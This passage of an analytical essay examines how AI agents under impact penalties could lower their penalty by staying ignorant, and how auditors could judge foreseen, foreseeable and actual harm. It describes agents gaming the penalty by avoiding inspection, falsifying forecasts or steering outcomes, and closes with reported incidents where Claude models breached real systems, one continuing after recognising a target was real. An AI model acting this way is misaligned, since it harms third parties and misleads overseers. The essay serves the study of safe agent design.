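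If c is above 0.5, the rule doesn't require an inspection, so R uses the forecast the agent already has, and the agent scores 1 for turning the valve blind. An agent facing a c of 0.49 averages 0.01 by looking, but it would score almost 1 if it could raise c to 0.51, so it would have a reason to bolt the covers down. Designers could remove the jump by always penalizing the agent for what a complete inquiry would reveal. But a complete enough inquiry would also reveal butterfly effects, which would saturate the penalty again.

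Someone also has to find out what the agent would have seen if it had looked. Auditors could lift the cover on a random tenth of the jobs and multiply the penalties for those jobs by ten. The expected penalty would be the same as if they checked every job, provided the agent can't tell which jobs they will choose.

Criminal law has a narrower rule for people who avoid finding things out, which the United States Supreme Court applied to patents in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a French firm's deep fryer, using one it bought in Hong Kong that carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he failed to find the French firm's patent. The Court held that someone is liable for encouraging others to infringe a patent only if they know of the infringement, but that wilful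 blindness counts as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning it.

An agent could copy Pentalpha by asking a second model for a forecast and withholding the readings that matter. The valve agent would probably escape the rule, because it gives the harmful layout a probability of only 50% and leaving a cover shut may not count as deliberate action. The Court rejected a looser test that required only indifference to a known risk. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, argued that wilful blindness isn't knowledge, and that how much blame it deserves may depend on a person's reasons for staying blind. Hand's rule is easier to apply in an impact penalty because it doesn't require anyone to read the agent's beliefs or motives.

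The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), divided cases where someone is at fault for their ignorance into two acts. A "benighting" act leaves the person ignorant, and a later, unwitting act does harm because of that ignorance. In her example, a doctor who hasn't kept up with his medical journal gives a premature baby too much oxygen, thinking this is best, and damages its eyes. Smith was inclined to blame him for not reading the journal rather than for the treatment.

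Designers could also apply the penalty when the agent decides not to look. Turning an unchecked valve increases expected contamination by 0.2, so the penalty would be 5 × 0.2 = 1, the full value of the job. Designers could calculate this without lifting the cover. If the agent left the town's whole plan unread and then turned 1,000 valves, that one omission would account for an expected 200 extra contaminated supplies. But the penalty would be too high if the agent then left the valves alone, so designers would have to predict what the agent would do without looking.

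A cruder rule rewards the job only if the log shows that the agent lifted the cover first. This ensures that the agent looks, but it could still avoid thinking about what it saw.

### Making uncertainty cost more than knowledge

Another option is to penalize the agent for the largest increase it hasn't ruled out. Before the agent looks, turning the valve might raise contamination by 0.4, so turning it scores −1 and the agent leaves it alone. Looking first still scores 0.5 on average. This reverses the effect of Jensen's inequality. A maximum can't be lower than an average, so for any fixed act, learning more can lower the expected penalty but never raise it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* similarly suggests that an agent will make its progress visible if it earns a reward only once the task is clearly complete.

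An upper estimate can also prevent useful work. Suppose the covers have rusted shut and each valve has only a 5% chance of being harmful. Turning 1,000 of them would add about 20 contaminated supplies and prevent about 380. The upper estimate is still 0.4, so the agent turns none. If the town had an old valve that did the same job but always raised the probability of contamination by 0.15, the agent would use it, because using it scores 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.25. Over 1,000 jobs, that would contaminate 150 more supplies than doing nothing.

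Designers can leave out unlikely possibilities, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' cautious predictor does. If a harmless layout has a 95% probability and a harmful one 5%, their rule ignores the harmful one when the cutoff α is above 0.05. The choice of α then determines whether the agent does anything.

Butterfly effects are a more basic difficulty. In the parity puzzle, flipping the agent's bit causes a hurricane under some arrangement of the unseen bits, so an upper estimate that allows for every arrangement would count all 1,000 homes against the agent whenever it flips the bit. With real weather, the same would be true of nearly every act.

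An agent that can reduce its uncertainty may go too far in doing so. It would give up as much as 0.5 to look under the cover, or as much as 50 if the job were worth 100 and μ rose in proportion. The 2019 paper on reward tampering gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences. A water agent might dig up gardens or read the engineers' private messages in search of the missing plan. Designers can include the damage from digging in R, but reading messages doesn't contaminate any water, so they would need separate limits on how the agent may gather information.

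### Charging measured outcomes during training

During training, designers can base the penalty on what happened instead of on the agent's forecast, since a simulator can run each job both with and without the agent's act. Suppose an agent predicts that a flush will foul the water of 2 households when the true average is 20. The false forecast doesn't lower its penalty, which will usually average within about 1.3 of 20 over 1,000 practice flushes.

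This also works for the valve if each pair of runs uses the same random numbers. Turning a harmful valve causes contamination in 40% of pairs that would otherwise have had clean water, and turning a helpful one never does. An agent that turns every valve without looking averages 0, while one that looks first averages 0.5. Training therefore favours looking, even if the agent never forms an explicit forecast.

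Comparing pairs of runs brings back butterfly effects unless designers average the differences before discarding their signs. But averaging them over all 1,000 valves rewards ignorance, because the 200 extra contaminated supplies cancel the 200 that the agent prevented, and turning valves blind scores 1 again.

Designers therefore have to decide which unknowns are noise and which the agent should have investigated. For the valve, they could average the effect over the weather for each layout, drop the sign of each result, and then average over layouts. Coarse outcome variables, such as a count of contaminated supplies, can partly serve the same purpose.

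Rare harms are harder to capture in training. Suppose an act has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fouling the water of a million households. Its expected impact is 10 households, but there is a 90% chance that 10,000 practice runs in a simulator would include no accidents. The agent would then learn that the act is harmless. Designers could make the accident 1,000 times as common in the simulator and divide its penalty by 1,000, but only if they had thought of that accident.

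Training an agent on outcomes can also teach it to steer them, as in the loan experiment where a model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. If the simulated covers never hide anything harmful, the agent may learn not to look under them.

### Which remedies stop which kinds of ignorance

In the table, "yes" means the remedy removes the gain from that kind of ignorance. The tests in the last column all had other purposes, and none involved an agent that could lower an impact penalty by knowing less.

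| Remedy | Leaving the cover shut | Leaving a stored plan unread | Falsely low forecasts | Replacing the predictor | Tests on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reference model | If the model has the plan | If the model has the plan | Yes | If the agent can't reach the model | Overseer's forecasts in MONA |
| Judging plans with the present predictor | No | No | No | Yes | None, on paper only |
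| World model trained only for accuracy | No | No | Yes | No | Common in ordinary training, but untested as a remedy for ignorance |
| Path-specific objective | If the default is to look | If the default is to read it | No | Yes | Grid world and simulated recommender |
| Charge for a reasonable inquiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, on paper only |
| Upper estimate of impact | Yes | If the agent treats its contents as unknown | No | No | Guardrail on a simulated slot machine |
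| Measured outcomes in training | Yes, except for rare harms | Yes, except for rare harms | Yes, except for rare harms | Yes, except for rare harms | Shopping chatbots trained with simulated hindsight |

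## Judging an agent's impact after the event

These remedies haven't been tested for this purpose, so anyone who uses one will have to check afterwards whether it worked. They will need figures for foreseen, foreseeable and actual impact, because it is impossible to tell from actual impact alone what the agent expected or should have expected.

### The audit

1. Before the agent acts, save its forecast, everything it has read, and a list of what it could have read but didn't. Save the reference model and its settings too.
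2. After the act, give the saved evidence to a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome, and ask what difference the act would make.
3. Have somebody else measure what happened and estimate the baseline, using the variables and end date that the designers chose in advance.
4. Compare the three figures.

If the reference model is a program, the auditor can run the saved copy. Hiding the outcome from people is harder. Engineers who see only jobs under investigation will guess that something went wrong, so the auditor should mix in plenty of jobs that went well. The evidence must also stop at the moment of the act, because a later entry, such as an order for bottled water, would reveal the outcome.

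For the water main, the expected number of households with fouled water is 2 in the agent's log and 20 in the engineers' forecast, while the number found by testing the taps is either 0 or 100. The two forecasts differ by 18 households whether or not the water stays clean. One flush is limited evidence about which forecast was better. Fouled water is ten times as likely at the engineers' 20% risk as at the agent's 2%, so it shifts the odds tenfold towards the engineers. Clean water shifts them towards the agent by a factor of only 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, so it would take 11 or 12 clean flushes to offset one bad one. Over 1,000 flushes, the agent's figure implies about 20 bad ones and the engineers' figure about 200, a difference an auditor could easily detect.

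### Eight possible results

Forecasts are numbers, so the auditor needs a cut-off for calling an effect foreseen or foreseeable. For the flush, 10 households is a natural choice, because with u = 10 and μ = 1, flushing stops being worthwhile at that impact.

| Foreseen | Foreseeable | Occurred | The agent | Its designers | The measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Took a known risk | Check whether the job justified it | The weight μ may be too low |
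| Yes | Yes | No | Took the same risk and was lucky | Make the same check | Actual impact misses the risk |
| Yes | No | Yes | Knew more than the reference model | Look for deliberate steering | The reference model is too weak |
| Yes | No | No | Was wrong, lucky or unsuccessful | Look for a failed attempt | One case can't show which forecast was better |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed a risk it should have seen | Find out why its forecast was low | Foreseen impact is too low |
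| No | Yes | No | Missed the same risk and was lucky | Make the same correction | Foreseen and actual impact are both too low |
| No | No | Yes | Had an accident | Update the reference model if there is a lesson | The penalty rightly ignored it, unless the model left out available evidence |
| No | No | No | Gave no sign of a fault | Check a sample anyway | Rare harms may still be missing |

The water main case belongs in one of the two rows for effects that were foreseeable but not foreseen. If the agent never checked the pipe's readings, its designers can penalize it for not checking. If it read them and still forecast that 2 households would be affected, they need to correct its world model.

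If the engineers are right, 80% of these badly judged flushes lead to no complaint, and a review that covers only accidents would miss them. The auditor should therefore also examine a random sample of uneventful jobs.

### Why the forecaster must not know the outcome

After an accident, people tend to think that someone should have foreseen it. Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading that one of the outcomes had occurred. Each of these groups read about a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

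English-speaking students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21.3% among students who weren't told the outcome and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups. In all of them, people who were told that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who weren't told, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

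Telling people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed what others had answered without that knowledge, and the difference was 8.7 points. The third task is close to what an auditor does when judging what an engineer could have foreseen. If the proper forecast for a flush were 5 households, a shift of 10.8 points would raise it to about 16, which is enough to make a worthwhile flush look reckless.

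Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a record of replication studies, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, including a preregistered study from 2025.

The evidence from mock negligence cases is more consistent. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a recording about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river, but employing one each winter would cost $100,000. A flood would cause $1,000,000 in damage. Under Hand's rule, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%.

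One group heard this testimony as part of a planning meeting and had to decide whether to hire the operator. The others heard nearly the same testimony as part of a trial after a flood and had to decide whether the city should have hired one. The judge also warned some of them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone.

| Condition | Students in favour of the operator |
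|---|---|
| Before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| After the flood, with the warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

A majority of students at the trial therefore condemned a decision that three quarters of those at the meeting would have made. The study was small, and it tested students individually rather than in juries that could deliberate. A trial may also make people more inclined to assign blame, although the students who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability.

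Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study that found hindsight bias in professional judges too. It describes the earlier evidence on judges as sparse and mixed, in contrast to the clear effect among students and potential jurors.

Since warnings don't work well, some legal scholars have suggested splitting a trial so that the jury decides on negligence before it learns the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski doubted that a court could hide the fact that there had been an accident. An auditor of AI agents can hide the outcome more easily by giving reviewers a mix of jobs that ended well and jobs that ended badly.

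A blind forecast can still be wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski pointed out that people may underestimate the likelihood of events that haven't happened yet, in which case the students at the meeting were the biased ones. An auditor can check for this by comparing the panel's blind forecasts with results over many jobs. The outcome of an accident is legitimate evidence for the next forecast, but it shouldn't be used to judge what the agent should have known before the accident.

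### Language models as judges

Developers often use a second language model to grade an agent's work, and such a judge might have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for hindsight bias. A model estimates what independent evaluators who don't know the true value of some quantity would guess, either with or without seeing that value itself. An estimate that moves towards the true value when the model has seen it indicates hindsight bias. An auditor could run the same test with records from the water main, telling only some copies of the judge that the water was fouled.

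Leaving the outcome out of the prompt may not be enough, because a model asked about a financial decision in September 2008 may have learned during training what happened next. *HindsightBench* (2026) measures this leakage in 15 models from seven companies. It also estimates when a model's usable knowledge ends. Running the test on a mid-priced commercial model costs $19–30. To judge an old incident, the auditor needs a model whose knowledge ends before it.

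Other recent work concerns related biases, not hindsight itself. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores influence a judge. It tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning as remedies on a single combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

Even a judge that can check the facts can be swayed by what others have said about the work. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also seen a false note from an earlier "expert" review gave the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99. In an audit, a complaint from the residents could sway the judge in a similar way, so the judge shouldn't see that either.

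### Degrees of blame

The table sorts cases but doesn't measure how much blame an agent deserves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a stated set of beliefs. They compare the act with each alternative and calculate

δ = max(0, P(outcome if the agent acts) − P(outcome under the alternative))

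The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The extra cost is 0 if the alternative costs no more than the act. Costs include effort, time and danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest of the figures for the individual alternatives.

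In one of their examples, six people will die if someone does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. Suppose he does nothing, although pulling the lever would have required no sacrifice. His blameworthiness is 0 for each of the five deaths he couldn't prevent, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. An impact penalty with inaction as its baseline would give him an R of 0, because he did nothing. An agent can therefore have low impact by this measure and still be blameworthy.

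Suppose somebody has to flush the water main, and the only alternative to the ordinary flush is a slow one that never fouls the water but has an extra cost of 2. With N = 10, an agent that chooses the ordinary flush has a blameworthiness for fouled water of 0.02 × 8/10 = 0.016 under its own beliefs and 0.20 × 8/10 = 0.16 under the engineers'. Both figures stay the same if the water stays clean, so moral luck doesn't affect blameworthiness under this definition. The choice of N is partly subjective, however, and with N = 4 the engineers' figure would drop to 0.10.

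Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't always want to use the agent's own probabilities, because a drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely and a lazy doctor may not have read a warning about a drug's side effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had from reading the warning. Their definition accepts any set of probabilities, so an auditor still has to choose a reference model to supply them.

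An individual agent's degree of blameworthiness can be misleadingly low when many agents contribute to the same harm. If each of a large group of fishermen expects the others to overfish, none of them can do much to save the stock, so each has low blameworthiness. Together they could have saved it, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. An auditor should therefore also assess a team of AI agents as if it were a single agent.

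Blameworthiness also doesn't show whether the agent wanted the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test for this by asking, roughly, whether the agent would have acted the same way if the act couldn't affect that outcome. In their example, Louis bombs a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, knowing that Sibella will be there too. He wouldn't have planted the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would have planted it if it couldn't affect Sibella, so he intended Rufus's death and only foresaw hers. An auditor could use this test to distinguish agents that accept an outcome as a side effect from agents that aim for it.

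### Finding out what the agent expected

When a language model agent leaves no separate forecasts, the reasoning it writes before acting is the most convenient evidence of what it foresaw.

This text can be incomplete, and it may not describe what determined the choice, as Tafveez's product-launch experiment showed. A written warning is still useful because it shows that the agent had considered the harm before it acted. A missing warning is much weaker evidence that the agent hadn't considered the harm, particularly if admitting foresight would raise its penalty.

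An auditor could also infer the forecast from the agent's choices. If an agent maximises U, with μ at 1, and flushes the main for a task score of 10, it must estimate the chance of fouling at below 10%. Simulating jobs with lower scores would narrow the range. If the agent flushes for a score of 3 but not for 1, its estimate is between 1% and 3%.

This works only if the auditor knows what the agent is maximising and the agent treats the simulation like the real job. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that behaviour may reveal little about an agent's beliefs once circumstances change, even if the agent maximises a known score and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it.

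In its main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each works in its usual patients. It then gets patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two world models could fit everything observed so far but lead to opposite choices. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI might think the second treatment's advantage over the first is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If its original predictions were only approximately right, the range widens to −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, observers can't rule out any decision.

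The paper also shows that an agent's behaviour can only put limits on what it believes about harm, when harm is judged person by person against a baseline decision. These limits can be wide, as in the earlier example of the unlabelled valves. Half the supplies stay clean if the agent leaves every valve alone, and half stay clean if it turns them all. These overall results fit two extreme possibilities. If the same supplies are contaminated either way, turning the valves harms none of them. If turning the valves contaminates every supply that would have been clean, it harms 50% of the total. Separate results for each layout would narrow the range to between 20% and 30%.

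Assuming that the agent predicts correctly is a serious limitation in an audit. An agent that was right about the water main would expect 20 households to have foul water, so the assumption would hide the mistake the auditor is looking for. The paper's results support its argument for building or recovering world models that people can examine directly.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

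Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where the agents' beliefs matter a great deal. Three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a breach.

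The models' written reasoning is the main evidence of what they believed.

| Model | Belief about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | At first that it was part of the exercise, later that it was real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | That it was simulated, after considering that it might be real | Released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems |
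| An internal research model | At first that it was simulated, later that it was real | Stopped |

Opus and the internal model changed their assessments partway through their runs, so an audit needs more than one forecast per run. Opus did not foresee harm to a real company early in its runs, but by the end it had recognized that the company was real and continued anyway.

Mythos is harder to classify. It wrote that releasing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded, for poor reasons, that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the authorities behind some security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, even when real computers began running the software. If its written reasoning reflects what it believed, it foresaw little or no real harm. But even a model that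 was 95% sure it was in a simulation would have foreseen a 5% chance of harming strangers, and an impact penalty should count that.

Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths to which Mythos had to go, that this was no longer just an exercise. That would make the harm foreseeable, but Anthropic already knew the outcome when it made this judgement. A fairer test would be to show security engineers the record up to the release, mixed with records from properly sealed tests, and ask them how likely each target was to be real.

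Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were acting on false information that Anthropic had given them. This explanation fits the internal model best and Opus worst. Anthropic says Opus continued because it believed the real target was part of the challenge, but reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic was in talks with METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, about an outside review with access to all the transcripts.

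The evaluators hadn't foreseen the breaches either. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review in July, although the earliest incident was in April. There had been warning signs, since the prompts set no limits on where the models could search and one fictional company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely. It found all three incidents within two days of starting to look.

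This puts the evaluators in the row for harm that was foreseeable, not foreseen, and did occur, although Anthropic drew up its list of missed precautions in hindsight too. Whether the harm was foreseeable also depends on how many runs the forecast covers. Only about one run in 23,500 led to a breach, so a forecaster could reasonably have called the risk from a single run tiny, but the same rate over the whole set of tests gives six breaches.
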